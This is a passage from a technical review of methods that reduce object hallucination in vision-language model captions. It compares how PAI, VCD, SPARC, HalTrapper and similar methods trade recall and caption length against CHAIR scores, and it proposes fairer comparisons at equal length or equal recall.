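Most of what a vision-language model mentions is true, so a method that is good at recognising false statements can still remove more true statements than false ones. Suppose a model makes 100 object mentions, of which 15 are false. A filter that removes 80% of the false mentions and 15% of the true ones deletes 12 false mentions and about 13 true ones. The share of false mentions drops from 15% to 4%, a large improvement on CHAIR-I. But if the model named 80% of the objects in the images before, it now names 68%, and F1 falls from 0.82 to 0.80.

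As models improve, the same filter deletes more true mentions for each false one. If only 5 of the 100 mentions are false, it deletes 4 false mentions and 14 true ones.

Decoding methods can leave out objects that are in the image, even though they do not delete finished words as this filter does. This can happen when they hold the model's attention on the same parts of the image, penalise the names of real objects, or end the caption early.

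### Attention that stays in one place

PAI increases the attention scores of all visual tokens before the software turns the scores into weights:

new score = score + α × |score|

This also changes how attention spreads within the image. Suppose two squares of a photograph have scores of 4 and 2. Weights depend on the exponentials of the scores, so the first square gets about 7 times the weight of the second. With α = 0.5, the scores become 6 and 3, and the ratio grows to about 20. Among positive scores, the boost therefore favours squares that already have the most attention, whether or not they matter for the next word. (Among negative scores, the gap narrows.)

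Jung, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Attention Never Fades*, examined the effect on whole captions. They expected a model that names many objects to attend to different parts of the image in turn. They had LLaVA-1.5 describe 3,000 images with and without the boost, and compared one layer's attention patterns over the image for the first 100 tokens of each caption. With the boost, the patterns were more alike and hardly changed as the caption went on. More attention also went to "sink" tokens, which receive a lot of attention throughout but are unrelated to the text.

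The captions also became more repetitive. Jung and colleagues had a language model rate how likely two sentences from the same caption were to describe the same visual content, and the boost raised these ratings. *HaloProbe* (2026) reports repetition and unnatural sentences from methods that amplify image attention or suppress language priors, although it proposes a competing method that works on the model's output.

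Repetition can make a caption lose objects without getting shorter. In *FADE*, Guo, Tang and colleagues (2026) found that PAI made LLaVA-1.5's captions 6% longer than greedy search did, but recall fell from 80.6% to 74.8%. PAI's boost may not account for all of this loss, because PAI also uses other decoding techniques.

### Penalties on real objects

Contrastive methods penalise words whose scores hardly depend on the picture, which can include words for real objects that the model detects poorly as well as invented ones. Suppose a photograph contains a small fork. The model gives "fork" a probability of 45% in the normal run and 50% in the weakened one, while "table" gets 30% and 12%. VCD's default formula gives values of 0.41 for "fork" and 0.75 for "table", so the model writes "table". If the same penalty applies whenever "fork" is a candidate, the caption may never mention it.

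OPERA's penalty depends on attention among earlier words, and it too can fall on a true word. In tests by Zheng and colleagues on LLaVA-1.5, recall fell from 81.0% with ordinary beam search to 77.6% with OPERA, while CHAIR-I fell only from 15.8% to 15.7%. OPERA therefore lost true objects and barely reduced hallucination.

The analysis behind FADE, Guo and colleagues' method, shows how useful the suppressed knowledge can be. Besides attention, each layer of a language model has a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately and stores much of the model's factual knowledge. Guo and colleagues measured how far attention and the feed-forward parts moved LLaVA-1.5's scores towards the right answer on 50 difficult yes-or-no questions. The feed-forward parts of layers 16 to 22 contributed +8.4 on average for the 40 questions that the model got right and −3.5 for the 10 that it got wrong.

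Guo and colleagues conclude that the language prior comes from these feed-forward parts, and FADE weakens one of them. For captions, the best setting switches off the feed-forward part of layer 20. But by their own figures, these parts helped with far more answers than they spoiled. FADE lowered LLaVA-1.5's CHAIR-I only from 14.8% to 14.1%, and recall fell from 80.6% to 78.7%.

### Captions that end early

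A model ends a caption by choosing a special end token over all the other tokens. If a method lowers the scores of words that would continue the description, the end token becomes more likely even if its own score stays the same.

Ending a caption early removes errors because many of them come late. *IKOD* (2025) reports that in eight models, hallucinated objects appeared on average 4.8 to 21.8 percentage points later in the caption than real ones, or about 5 to 22 words later in a 100-word caption. A cut that removes many false mentions will therefore usually remove true ones as well.

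*Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA* (2026) describes an intervention that shortened captions from 61.1 to 29.6 words on average and reduced recall from 78% to 70%. Recall fell by only about a tenth although the captions lost about half their words, perhaps because models name the most prominent objects first and return to them later. Recall counts only objects, so it understates the loss. The missing words may also have described colours, positions and actions.

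The steering method VTI shows the same effect on LLaVA-1.5. Liu and colleagues found that recall fell from 77.3% to 66.6% along with the 29% drop in caption length. *Entropy-Gated Dynamic Rectification for Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that VTI shortened captions by 18% and lowered CHAIR-S from 53% to 36%. CHAIR-I did not improve, so a given object mention was about as likely to be false as it was without VTI.

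### How SPARC selects parts of the image

Jung and colleagues designed SPARC to strengthen the image's influence without fixing attention on the same squares. It selects visual tokens whose attention has just risen sharply, instead of those with the most attention. On LLaVA-1.5, it works like this:

1. At each decode step, the software reads the attention on every visual token in layer 20 and averages it over the heads.
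2. It compares this figure with a running average for the same token, in which the previous step has a weight of 90% and all earlier steps together have 10%.
3. It selects the token if the relative increase is above 1.5, which means that the attention is more than 2.5 times the running average.
4. It multiplies the selected token's cached values by 1.1 in every layer.

The relative increase is:

relative increase = (current attention − running average) ÷ running average

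Suppose a square that shows a cat's ear usually gets 0.2% of the attention and now gets 0.6%. Its relative increase is 2, so SPARC selects it. A sink token whose share rises from 5% to 6% has a relative increase of only 0.2, so SPARC does not select it, even though its share is much larger.

The changed values stay in the cache, so the effect accumulates. A square selected five times contributes 1.1⁵, or about 1.6, times what it otherwise would. This counteracts the decline in the image's share of attention as the caption grows. Multiplying the values also leaves the attention weights for that step unchanged, whereas PAI's boost gives some tokens more weight at the expense of others. SPARC does little arithmetic, but it requires the attention weights at every decode step, and most fast attention software does not return them.

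### What the SPARC experiments found

Jung and colleagues compared SPARC with four other methods on LLaVA-1.5, including Volcano, in which a model criticises and revises its own first answer. They limited each caption to 512 tokens and averaged the CHAIR results over five random samples of 500 photographs. For CLAIR, they used GPT-4o to compare the captions with detailed ones written by humans, taken from two collections, IIW-400 and DOCCI.

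| Method | Precision | Recall | CHAIR-S | CLAIR, IIW-400 | CLAIR, DOCCI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.70 | 79.46 | 53.96 | 56.36 | 59.26 |
| OPERA | 84.54 | 78.82 | 55.68 | 51.02 | 56.81 |
| VCD | 83.22 | 77.50 | 57.92 | 52.16 | 55.60 |
| Volcano | 87.64 | 77.82 | 46.16 | 55.84 | 61.09 |
| PAI | 90.64 | 72.44 | 34.92 | 56.86 | 60.09 |
| SPARC | 87.72 | 79.98 | 51.52 | 61.49 | 62.70 |

PAI raised precision by 5.9 points but lowered recall by 7.0. SPARC raised precision by 3.0 points and recall by 0.5, or about one more object for every 190 annotated. Because that recall gain is so small, the experiment is better evidence that SPARC preserves detail than that it adds detail.

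Jung and colleagues write that all the other methods sacrifice recall to increase precision. That is true of PAI and Volcano, but OPERA and VCD lowered both precision and recall.

Someone who needs captions without any invented objects would still be better off with PAI than with SPARC, despite the lost detail. About half of SPARC's captions contained at least one invented object, compared with about a third of PAI's. Jung and colleagues explain that SPARC's effect builds up as the caption grows, so it does less to prevent early errors.

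The CLAIR scores probably overstate SPARC's advantage. Its settings for LLaVA-1.5 were the ones that scored highest on IIW-400, one of the two test collections, while the other methods used settings from earlier research. With a selection threshold of 0.5 instead of 1.5, SPARC scored 52.03 on IIW-400, lower than the unmodified model. With the threshold at 1.5, it beat the unmodified model by 5.1 points on IIW-400 and 3.4 on DOCCI. The gains were larger on LLaVA-NeXT, at 6.1 and 4.5 points, but the stronger Qwen2-VL gained only 1.4 points on each collection.

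People also compared the methods on 100 LLaVA-1.5 captions of IIW-400 images. They preferred SPARC to the unmodified model on both precision and recall. SPARC did better on recall than simple amplification of all visual tokens, but slightly worse on precision. These results support the automatic scores, although 100 captions from one older model are a small sample.

Two further tests suggest that the strength of amplification matters as well as the choice of tokens. When Jung and colleagues amplified every visual token by a factor of 1.007 at each step, the CLAIR score on IIW-400 still rose from 56.4 to 59.1, so amplifying the whole image need not make captions worse. When they raised SPARC's factor from 1.1 to 1.12, its precision rose to about PAI's level. Its recall fell slightly below the unmodified model's but was still higher than PAI's.

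### True objects lost for each false one

Published CHAIR scores allow a rough version of the filter calculation for real methods. The calculation starts with 100 object mentions by the unmodified model and assumes that true mentions change in proportion to recall. CHAIR-I then gives the number of false mentions. In Jung and colleagues' test, PAI reduces true mentions from 84.7 to 77.2 and false mentions from 15.3 to 8.0.

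The table shows the results for LLaVA-1.5. VISTA is another steering method. RVSD, from Liu and colleagues, sets aside most visual tokens and retrieves some when the model is uncertain. HalTrapper is Zheng and colleagues' method.

| Source | Method | False mentions removed | True mentions removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jung and colleagues | PAI | 7.3 | 7.5 |
| Guo and colleagues | PAI | 6.2 | 6.1 |
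| Guo and colleagues | VISTA | 10.2 | 19.0 |
| Guo and colleagues | FADE | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| Liu and colleagues | VTI | 4.5 | 11.6 |
| Liu and colleagues | RVSD | 6.6 | 3.2 |
| Zheng and colleagues | HalTrapper | 3.1 | 0.2 |
| Jung and colleagues | SPARC | 3.4 | −0.6 (a gain) |

These are estimates, because CHAIR-I counts repeated mentions and recall does not, but the differences are large. VISTA had the lowest CHAIR-S in Guo and colleagues' comparison, at 19.2% against 49.8% for greedy search, but its recall was only 62.6%. It removed almost two true mentions for every false one. PAI removed about one true mention for every false one in both papers. The three methods with clearly better ratios were all tested in the papers that proposed them, so independent tests would be useful.

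The results also depend on the model. In Guo and colleagues' tests on mPLUG-Owl2, PAI lowered CHAIR-I from 17.1% to 14.5% and slightly raised recall. On InstructBLIP, it shortened captions by a third and cut recall from 73.7% to 58.1%, while CHAIR-I hardly changed. VTI lowered recall by only one point on LLaVA-NeXT, much less than on LLaVA-1.5, and made the captions slightly longer. RVSD lowered recall by 2.9 points on LLaVA-1.5 but raised it by 4.2 points on LLaVA-NeXT, from 59.5% to 63.7%.

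There is less evidence on more recent models. None of the five methods that Guo and colleagues tried on InternVL3-8B lowered its CHAIR-S of 29.2%. They suggest that stronger models have well-tuned language priors, which aggressive changes easily disrupt. Another possible reason, based on the filter arithmetic, is that only 7.4% of this model's object mentions were false to begin with.

On Qwen3-VL-8B, VCD reduced the share of captions containing a hallucinated object (CHAIR-S) from 57.4% to 26.6%, but the share of object mentions that were hallucinated (CHAIR-I) fell only from 10.3% to 8.0%. The captions probably named far fewer objects, since the error rate per mention fell much less than the share of captions with an error. Guo and colleagues report no recall for this model, so their results can't confirm this.

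### Why VCD's results disagree

Tests of VCD on LLaVA-1.5 differ even on whether it adds or removes detail. Yin, Yu and colleagues (2026) report one of these tests in *PLANE*. They built a benchmark called GIFT, which has 206 images with 2,120 hand-annotated facts about objects, attributes and relations.

| Source | False content, without → with VCD | Detail, without → with VCD |
|---|---|---|
| Jung and colleagues | CHAIR-I 15.3% → 16.8% | Recall 79.5% → 77.5% |
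| Guo and colleagues | CHAIR-I 14.8% → 16.5% | Recall 80.6% → 82.1% |
| Liu and colleagues | CHAIR-I 15.9% → 14.9% | Recall 77.3% → 77.2% |
| Zheng and colleagues | CHAIR-I 18.8% → 16.9% | Recall 76.4% → 78.8% |
| Yin and colleagues | GIFT hallucination 23.4% → 25.3% | GIFT coverage 53.0% → 53.6% |

The choice of baseline probably explains part of the disagreement. Liu and colleagues and Zheng and colleagues compared VCD with random sampling, and both found that it reduced CHAIR-I with little or no loss of recall. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, switching the unmodified model from greedy search to sampling was itself harmful, raising CHAIR-S from 52.2% to 58.6% and cutting recall from 80.3% to 76.4%. Jung and colleagues' baseline scores are close to those for greedy search, so if they ran VCD with sampling, as is normal, the sampling could account for VCD's losses in both precision and recall.

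Yin and colleagues' result is different, because they used the same sampling temperature for every method. VCD also raised the share of descriptions with a hallucinated object on AMBER from 36.5% to 38.1%, which supports the finding that it increases false content. The gain in coverage comes only from GIFT and is too small to mean much, especially since GIFT's automatic judge agreed with people on 83.7% of facts.

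*Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?* (2026) reports that VCD and M3ID increased both detail and errors on LLaVA-NeXT. It attributes this to contrastive methods strengthening words that depend on the image, which makes the model describe more. VCD can therefore have the opposite problem to PAI or VTI, producing longer descriptions with more real objects and more hallucinated ones.

### Penalising only suspected objects

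HalTrapper first tries to identify objects the model is likely to invent. It lets the model write a caption, then adds "There is also" so that the model names another object, which often isn't in the picture. Zheng and colleagues had found that invented objects in a caption tend to share similar, scattered attention patterns, so HalTrapper flags objects in the caption whose attention pattern closely resembles that of the extra object. It also prompts the model to describe what might lie outside the frame, and flags objects that the model repeatedly mentions there but doesn't recognise in the picture.

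The software then generates a new caption with contrastive decoding. It runs the model a second time with the names of the flagged objects added to the prompt, which makes the model more likely to mention them. Subtracting the second run's scores from the first's makes these objects and related words less likely to appear in the caption, and should affect other objects much less.

With greedy search on LLaVA-1.5, CHAIR-S fell from 52.2% to 41.6%, while recall fell from 80.3% to 80.1% and length hardly changed. Recall rose slightly with sampling and beam search, although the arrows in the paper's results table wrongly mark these changes as decreases. On AMBER, Cover rose by 1.3 points for LLaVA-1.5 and 0.9 for Janus Pro, but fell by 0.9 for Qwen2-VL.

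This is the best evidence so far that a decoding method can reduce hallucination substantially without losing objects. However, HalTrapper processes at least three times as many output tokens as normal decoding, because it needs a draft, several imagined answers and a final caption with two branches. On Janus Pro, the simpler VCD did about as well, with a Cover of 66.2% and a hallucinated object in 32.5% of descriptions, compared with 66.5% and 32.7% for HalTrapper.

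Other claims to preserve detail have weaker support. Xu and colleagues write that their method preserves the richness of descriptions, citing an F1 of 76.4 and a CHAIR-I of 4.9% on LLaVA-1.5. If their F1 uses 1 − CHAIR-I as precision, recall was about 64%, only slightly above VISTA's 62.6%, although a lower token budget could also reduce recall. In *Residual Decoding*, Chen, Chu and colleagues (2026) conclude that their method improves open-ended captions, but their CHAIR results include neither recall nor caption length.

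### Whether the loss is necessary

*Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?* found that methods that reduced hallucination on LLaVA-NeXT usually reduced detail too. The correlation between CHAIR-S and recall was 0.73, and between the corresponding AMBER measures 0.70. But a correlation of 0.73 accounts for only about half of the variation (0.73² = 0.53), and part of the correlation comes from how CHAIR-S is defined, because every additional object gives a caption another chance to fail. Two methods, CAAC and CEI, reduced hallucination and kept recall.

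How much true detail a method loses depends on how well it can tell false objects from real ones. On LLaVA-1.5's captions, Zheng and colleagues' detector caught 43.3% of invented objects at a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of real ones. Using only an object's position in the caption, at the same error rate, caught 4.3%. If 15 of every 100 mentions are false, deleting everything the detector flags would remove between six and seven false mentions and about four true ones. Deleting by position would remove as many true mentions but fewer than one false one. A method that works mainly by ending captions early therefore loses several true mentions for each false one it removes.

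Research on trained models also suggests that much of the lost detail is recoverable. *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?* (2026) examines four models trained on preferred answers to reduce hallucination. Their recall was between 65.1% and 76.2%, compared with 80.5% for the original model. The original model's captions named about half the objects the retrained models missed.

The researchers then added objects to the retrained models' captions if the original model had named them with high confidence. For three of the models, this brought recall to within one point of the original model's, while the hallucination rate stayed 1.1 to 5.2 points lower. This method requires captions from two models, but the results show that retraining had suppressed objects the original model could identify with confidence.

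Some of the trade-off will remain for objects that a model barely detects. If a real fork and a hallucinated one produce nearly the same scores and attention, a decoding rule that removes one will often remove the other. Better visual information can help in such cases. Yin and colleagues' own method, PLANE, adds components to the vision encoder that specialise in objects, attributes and relations, but unlike a decoding method, it requires training. On LLaVA-1.5, it lowered GIFT's hallucination rate from 23.4% to 20.3% and raised coverage slightly, from 53.0% to 54.1%.

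## Separating fewer errors from shorter captions

A method that shortens captions can improve its CHAIR scores without making the model more accurate. Suppose each object a model names has a 10% chance of being absent from the picture, independently of the others. A caption that names eight objects then has a 57% chance of containing at least one error (1 − 0.9⁸), and a caption that names four has a 34% chance (1 − 0.9⁴). Naming half as many objects would therefore lower CHAIR-S from 57% to 34%. CHAIR-I would stay at 10% in this example, but in practice it usually falls too, because false objects tend to come late in a caption.

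An experiment in the supplement to *Cross-Modal Attention Calibration for LVLM Hallucination Mitigation* isolates the effect of caption length. With one version of the paper's method, LLaVA-1.5 wrote captions averaging 146 words. When the researchers raised the probability of the end token by a fixed amount and changed nothing else, captions shrank to 102 words, CHAIR-S fell from 61.6% to 44.8%, CHAIR-I fell from 17.1% to 13.8%, and recall fell from 81.8% to 75.7%. (The printed table seems to have the two CHAIR labels swapped.) Two other versions, with captions of 101 and 102 words, scored similarly, with a CHAIR-S of 47% to 48% and a recall of about 76%.

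The prompt strongly affects caption length. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Toward a Stable, Fair, and Comprehensive Evaluation of Object Hallucination*, had 12 models describe 256 photographs with 25 different instructions. With one instruction, MiniGPT-4 wrote 11-word descriptions and Gemini Pro Vision wrote 97-word descriptions. Within each of the 12 models, instructions that produced longer descriptions also produced more errors, with a correlation of at least 0.91 between average length and CHAIR-S.

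*HalluCXR* (2026), which tested models on chest X-rays, found that length also predicts errors in a more recent model, Gemini 3 Flash. If one hallucinated and one correct answer were picked at random, the hallucinated one would be longer about 90% of the time. A longer answer has more chances to contain an error, so this doesn't mean that each statement in it is less reliable.

### One method at three token budgets

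*Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA*, by Sandhu, Senapati and Kammachi (2026), shows how hard it is to separate fewer errors from shorter captions. They tested LLaVA-1.5-7B on 400 COCO photographs, using a trained adapter and a decoding-time controller that both act on the same 32 of the model's 1,024 attention heads. They chose heads whose attention to the image drops when the model names an object that isn't in the image, and whose removal changes the probability of the false word.

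The adapter is a small set of extra weights. Sandhu and colleagues trained it on pairs of captions, with a human COCO caption as the preferred answer and one of the model's own hallucinated captions as the rejected one. COCO captions are short, so the adapter also learned to write short captions.

The controller needs no training. At each step, it calculates the average share of attention that the 32 heads give to the image. If the share is below 8%, it subtracts a penalty from the logit of every word on a list of COCO objects:

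penalty = 10 × (0.08 − share of attention on the image)

At a share of 5%, the penalty is 0.3, which lowers the odds of an object word against other words by about a quarter. The largest possible penalty is 0.8, which divides the odds by 2.2. Because the penalty is the same for all objects, the controller can't make "carrot" more likely relative to "fork". It can only make the model more likely to choose a word that doesn't name an object.

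In the main test, the adapter alone cut the average caption from 61.1 to 27.6 words. The controller alone left the length almost unchanged, at 62.1 words, and lowered CHAIR-S from 37.0% to 31.0%. It also lowered CHAIR-I from 15.6% to 14.1%, but that change was not statistically significant (p = 0.21). With both parts, CHAIR-S fell to 23.0% and CHAIR-I to 9.6%, while the average caption shrank to 29.6 words and recall dropped to 70%. The adapter therefore accounts for the shorter captions and most of the improvement.

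Sandhu and colleagues then gave every method the same token budget. The table shows CHAIR-S, with the average word count in brackets. SPIN is another decoding method that suppresses attention heads with low attention to the image.

| Method | 64 tokens | 80 tokens | 128 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 28.0% (49.5) | 36.5% (60.8) | 51.3% (84.2) |
| VCD | 29.0% (48.8) | 38.5% (60.4) | 51.0% (84.0) |
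| SPIN | 30.3% (48.8) | 36.8% (58.4) | 47.5% (78.2) |
| Controller only | 26.8% (49.3) | 31.0% (62.1) | 49.3% (83.9) |
| Adapter only | 22.3% (28.4) | 26.5% (27.6) | 22.3% (45.0) |
| Adapter and controller | 21.5% (27.9) | 23.0% (29.6) | 21.5% (43.7) |

The unmodified model's CHAIR-S nearly doubles as the budget grows, while the full method's stays near 22%, so the method's relative advantage rises from 23% to 58%. Sandhu and colleagues acknowledge that a shared budget only sets a maximum length and doesn't make the captions equally long. They call a test at equal length the most important missing control, but still conclude that shorter captions cannot explain the whole reduction.

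The table does not support that conclusion. With 128 tokens, the full method writes 43.7 words, nearly as many as the unmodified model writes with 64. Between the two smaller budgets, the unmodified model's CHAIR-S rises by about 0.75 points per extra word. At that rate, its CHAIR-S would be about 24% at 43.7 words, compared with 21.5% for the full method. The same calculation for CHAIR-I gives 9.0% for the unmodified model, compared with 9.2% for the full method. At equal length, most of the advantage disappears. This estimate is rough, and it ignores recall. In the main test, the method kept about 90% of the unmodified model's recall with half the words, so it names more real objects per word. Recall at each budget would show how much this matters, but the paper gives recall only for the main test.

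The full method's steady CHAIR-S is also hard to explain. With greedy search, a larger token budget can only add text to the end of a caption, so any error in the first 80 tokens remains at 128. Yet the full method's CHAIR-S fell from 23.0% to 21.5%, and the adapter's from 26.5% to 22.3%. Either these runs did not use greedy search, or they differed in something besides the token budget.

The controller's results matter most to someone who wants only a decoding method. Compared with the unmodified model, it kept 5 more captions out of 400 free of errors at 64 tokens, 22 more at 80 and 8 more at 128. The main test seems to have had an 80-token limit, since its results for the adapter, the controller and the full method are identical to those in the 80-token column. The reported drop from 37% to 31% therefore comes from the limit at which the controller did best.

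An adapter trained on randomly chosen heads did not reduce hallucination. On the same 200 images, its CHAIR-S was 40.0%, compared with 10.0% for the adapter trained on the selected heads. The choice of heads clearly matters, but without caption lengths for this test, we can't rule out that the adapter on the selected heads scored lower because it learned to end captions earlier.

Training can reduce hallucination without shortening captions this much. *When Prompts Override Vision* (2026) compared three ways of building pairs of preferred and rejected descriptions. All three reduced hallucination, but one shortened captions by more than 70%, while the other two kept them closer to their original length.

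### Length or context

Researchers disagree about why errors gather towards the end of a caption. A common explanation is that small errors and uncertainties build up as the text gets longer. Zheng and colleagues argue that the model's reliance on its context, especially the text it has already written, matters more than length itself. They measure where each error occurs as a fraction of the caption:

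position = place of the object in the caption ÷ length of the caption

Their main evidence is that errors began earlier when they cropped the image or added true sentences to the request. The more sentences they added, the earlier the errors began.

Adding sentences is a weak test of whether context matters more than length, because it also lengthens the text the model has to process. Cropping the picture avoids that problem and also helps to rule out another explanation for late errors. Feng and colleagues found that models describe smaller and smaller objects as a caption goes on, so late errors might reflect objects that are hard to see. If object size were the whole explanation, errors should not come earlier in captions of cropped pictures, where the remaining objects are larger.

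Zheng and colleagues also gave the models five different prompts for each image. On average, about 30% of the hallucinated objects appeared in only one of the five answers, and the rest appeared in at least two. Errors that accumulated at random would probably repeat less often.

A more direct test is to shorten the context while keeping the output equally long. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Summary-Guided Decoding* (Min, Kim and colleagues, 2024) does this by summarising the text after each sentence. The model predicts nouns, adjectives and numbers from the image and the summary, and all other words from the full text. With LLaVA-1.5's captions fixed at 256 tokens, CHAIR-S was 54.0% with summaries and 67.5% with greedy search, while recall was almost the same. This is good evidence that context contributes to late errors. But more than half the captions still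 contained a hallucinated object, so context is probably not the only cause.

Feng and colleagues similarly argued in 2024 that more detail need not bring more errors, partly because CHAIR flags some correct details as errors and partly because earlier text can mislead the model. In one example, LLaVA-1.5 counted five people in a picture after writing "several", but four when the researchers hid its first sentence from it.

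Their method, differentiated beam decoding, therefore collects facts about the image separately before writing the caption:

1. The software runs several searches in parallel, each for one short statement about the image. It scores statements by their probability and by how much they differ from one another.
2. It selects up to ten statements that are likely and don't repeat each other.
3. The model writes a caption from the image and the selected statements.

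On LLaVA-1.5, the CLIP-based score for detail rose from 25.5 with greedy search to 25.8, and the score for correctness rose from 28.3 to 28.4. On MiniGPT-4, detail rose from 25.3 to 26.2, but correctness fell from 25.8 to 25.7. These changes are too small to settle the question. The model also writes the final caption in the usual way, so its earlier sentences can still influence later ones.

If context is the main cause of late errors, a method can reduce them without shortening captions. The measurement problem would remain, because stopping early improves CHAIR whatever causes those errors.

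### Comparing captions of equal length

A token budget is the simplest control for caption length, but it has no effect on a method that stops well before the limit. Min and colleagues fixed the length of each caption instead. With a limit of 512 tokens, greedy search had a CHAIR-S of 51.5% and a recall of 79.1%. When captions had to be 512 tokens long, these rose to 69.5% and 84.1%.

Fixing the length of captions makes the comparison fair, but it means testing text that the model would not normally write, and the quality can be much lower. On a scale from 1 to 5, GPT-4o rated the writing of M3ID's captions at 4.85 when they were 64 tokens long and 2.39 when they were 256.

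Another option is to let models stop when they choose, then compare captions within the same range of lengths. Shi, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *EVA-Cap*, did this for two trained models that describe videos with sound. DiaDem had the lower hallucination rate overall, at 15.5% compared with 17.0% for EVA-Cap, but the result depended on length:

| Caption length | DiaDem | EVA-Cap |
|---|---|---|
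| Under 700 tokens | 18.6% | 17.4% |
| 700 to 999 tokens | 17.7% | 16.8% |
| 1,000 tokens or more | 14.9% | 17.0% |

If the overall rate is an average over captions, about 80% of DiaDem's captions must be in the longest group. EVA-Cap's advantage therefore applies to lengths that DiaDem seldom produces. The groups may also contain different videos for each model, because a long or eventful video tends to get a longer caption. Comparing only videos whose two captions fall in the same length group would avoid this problem, but could leave few examples.

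Wei and colleagues use all the captions by fitting a line to each model's results under the 25 instructions. With length in words and CHAIR-S in percent, two of their lines are:

InstructBLIP: CHAIR-S = 0.531 × length − 5.0

LLaVA: CHAIR-S = 0.292 × length + 8.6

InstructBLIP has a lower CHAIR-S than LLaVA at 30 words (11% compared with 17%), but a higher one at 90 words (43% compared with 35%). The CHAIR-S lines cross at about 57 words and the CHAIR-I lines at about 78, so the two measures rank the models differently for captions between these lengths. Wei and colleagues also report the slope of each line, which shows how quickly errors increase with length. One weakness is that instructions can change what a model describes as well as how much it writes.

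Dividing errors by length is a poor substitute for matching captions. Shi and colleagues tried adding a reward for precision when training their model. Captions shortened from 748 to 625 tokens and the hallucination rate fell from 17.7% to 16.2%, but hallucinations per 1,000 tokens rose from 8.1 to 8.9 and the model missed more events. A model can lower the per-token figure by adding empty phrases, so the lower figure for the longer captions doesn't necessarily mean they were more accurate.

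Captions of similar length can name different numbers of objects. The method in *Entropy-Gated Dynamic Rectification for Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* shortened captions by only 9%, from 96.1 to 87.6 words. The share of captions containing a hallucinated object (CHAIR-S) fell from 53% to 29%, but the share of named objects that were hallucinated (CHAIR-I) fell only from 15.3% to 13.6%. Unless the errors became concentrated in fewer captions, the new captions must name far fewer objects.

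Researchers could instead compare captions on the same number of objects. If one caption names five objects and another nine, they could score only the first five in each. This removes the advantage of naming fewer objects, but it ignores the later part of the longer caption, where errors are most common. It also gives the longer caption no credit for any real objects it adds.

### Comparing captions of equal detail

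Plotting errors against recall avoids having to choose a single caption length. Most decoding methods have a setting for their strength, such as α in VCD. Researchers can run the method at several strengths, starting from zero, and plot recall on the horizontal axis and CHAIR-S on the vertical axis. They can then draw a second curve for the unmodified model by stopping it at different lengths. If a method only shortens captions, its results will lie on the unmodified model's curve, but if it helps the model tell real objects from false ones, they will lie below it.

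Few papers publish such a sweep. Sandhu and colleagues varied the strength of their adapter on 200 images and found that the controller lowered CHAIR-S at every setting. They did not plot recall, so the sweep does not show how much detail was lost at each setting.

Min and colleagues compare errors with recall, but they vary caption length and keep each method's strength fixed. The table gives CHAIR-S and then recall for LLaVA-1.5 on 200 images. The last column shows results for the version of summary-guided decoding in which the model writes its own summaries.

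| Length | Greedy search | VCD | M3ID | Summary-guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 tokens | 27.0 / 65.3 | 24.0 / 66.1 | 20.5 / 65.6 | 22.5 / 65.0 |
| 128 tokens | 53.0 / 78.9 | 63.0 / 78.4 | 46.5 / 76.4 | 43.5 / 78.1 |
| 256 tokens | 67.5 / 83.1 | 82.5 / 84.1 | 62.0 / 80.3 | 54.0 / 83.3 |
| 512 tokens | 69.5 / 84.1 | 83.0 / 85.6 | 65.5 / 81.2 | 59.0 / 83.8 |

Summary-guided decoding has a lower CHAIR-S than greedy search at every length, and its recall is at most 0.8 points lower, so its curve lies clearly below that of greedy search. At 64 tokens, however, M3ID has a lower CHAIR-S and a higher recall than summary-guided decoding, although Min and colleagues say their method offers the best trade-off at all lengths.

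M3ID has a lower CHAIR-S than greedy search at equal caption length but a higher one at equal recall. At 256 tokens, its CHAIR-S is 62%, 5.5 points below that of greedy search, but its recall is only 80.3%. Greedy search reaches that recall with captions between 128 and 256 tokens long, and linear interpolation between its results at those two lengths gives a CHAIR-S of about 58%. On CHAIR-I, M3ID keeps a small advantage at equal recall, with 13.5% compared with about 14.3% for greedy search.

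The curves for VCD and greedy search cross. To choose between them, a reader can work as follows:

1. Decide how much recall the application needs, for example 75%.
2. Find the results on either side of that figure. For both methods, these are the results at 64 and 128 tokens.
3. Estimate CHAIR-S on a straight line between them. For greedy search, this is 27 + (75 − 65.3) ÷ (78.9 − 65.3) × (53 − 27), or about 46%. For VCD, it is about 52%, so greedy search is better.
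4. Repeat the calculation for other levels of recall that would be acceptable. At 67%, greedy search has a CHAIR-S of about 30% and VCD about 27%, so VCD is better.

The curves cross at a recall of about 70%, where both methods have a CHAIR-S of about 35%. On these figures, VCD is better for brief captions and greedy search for fuller ones. Averaging over all lengths would hide this difference.

A crossing is less reliable when it depends on only a few captions. With 200 images, VCD's advantage at 64 tokens comes from six captions, while greedy search's advantage at 128 tokens comes from 20. Sandhu and colleagues, with twice as many images, found VCD slightly worse than the unmodified model at 64 tokens. VCD's advantage for short captions may therefore be due to chance.

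Such a curve also doesn't measure writing quality. With captions fixed at 256 tokens, GPT-4o rated greedy search at 4.46 out of 5 and summary-guided decoding at 3.75. When the model could end the caption itself, the ratings were 4.90 and 4.84, so summary-guided decoding loses quality mostly in captions that run past the point where the model would have stopped.

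## Testing the gain against cheaper controls

A mitigation method is worth its overhead only if no method with less overhead gives the same gain. Greedy search takes no more computation than sampling, and adding a fixed number to the score for "yes" takes almost none. Two groups of researchers have compared contrastive decoding with controls like these and found that, for the best-known methods, most of the reported gain disappears.

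### A push towards "yes"

*The Mirage of Performance Gains* (Yin, Si and Wang, 2025) tests VCD and SID on POPE's yes-or-no questions about objects, using LLaVA-1.5-7B with greedy search. The table shows results for two sets of questions, one with images from the COCO dataset and one with images from the GQA dataset.

| Questions | Method | Accuracy | Share of "yes" answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, random objects | None | 87.1% | 39.2% |
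| COCO, random objects | VCD | 88.6% | 46.4% |
| COCO, random objects | SID | 87.9% | 42.3% |
| GQA, adversarial objects | None | 80.9% | 54.0% |
| GQA, adversarial objects | VCD | 78.0% | 63.3% |
| GQA, adversarial objects | SID | 79.9% | 57.8% |

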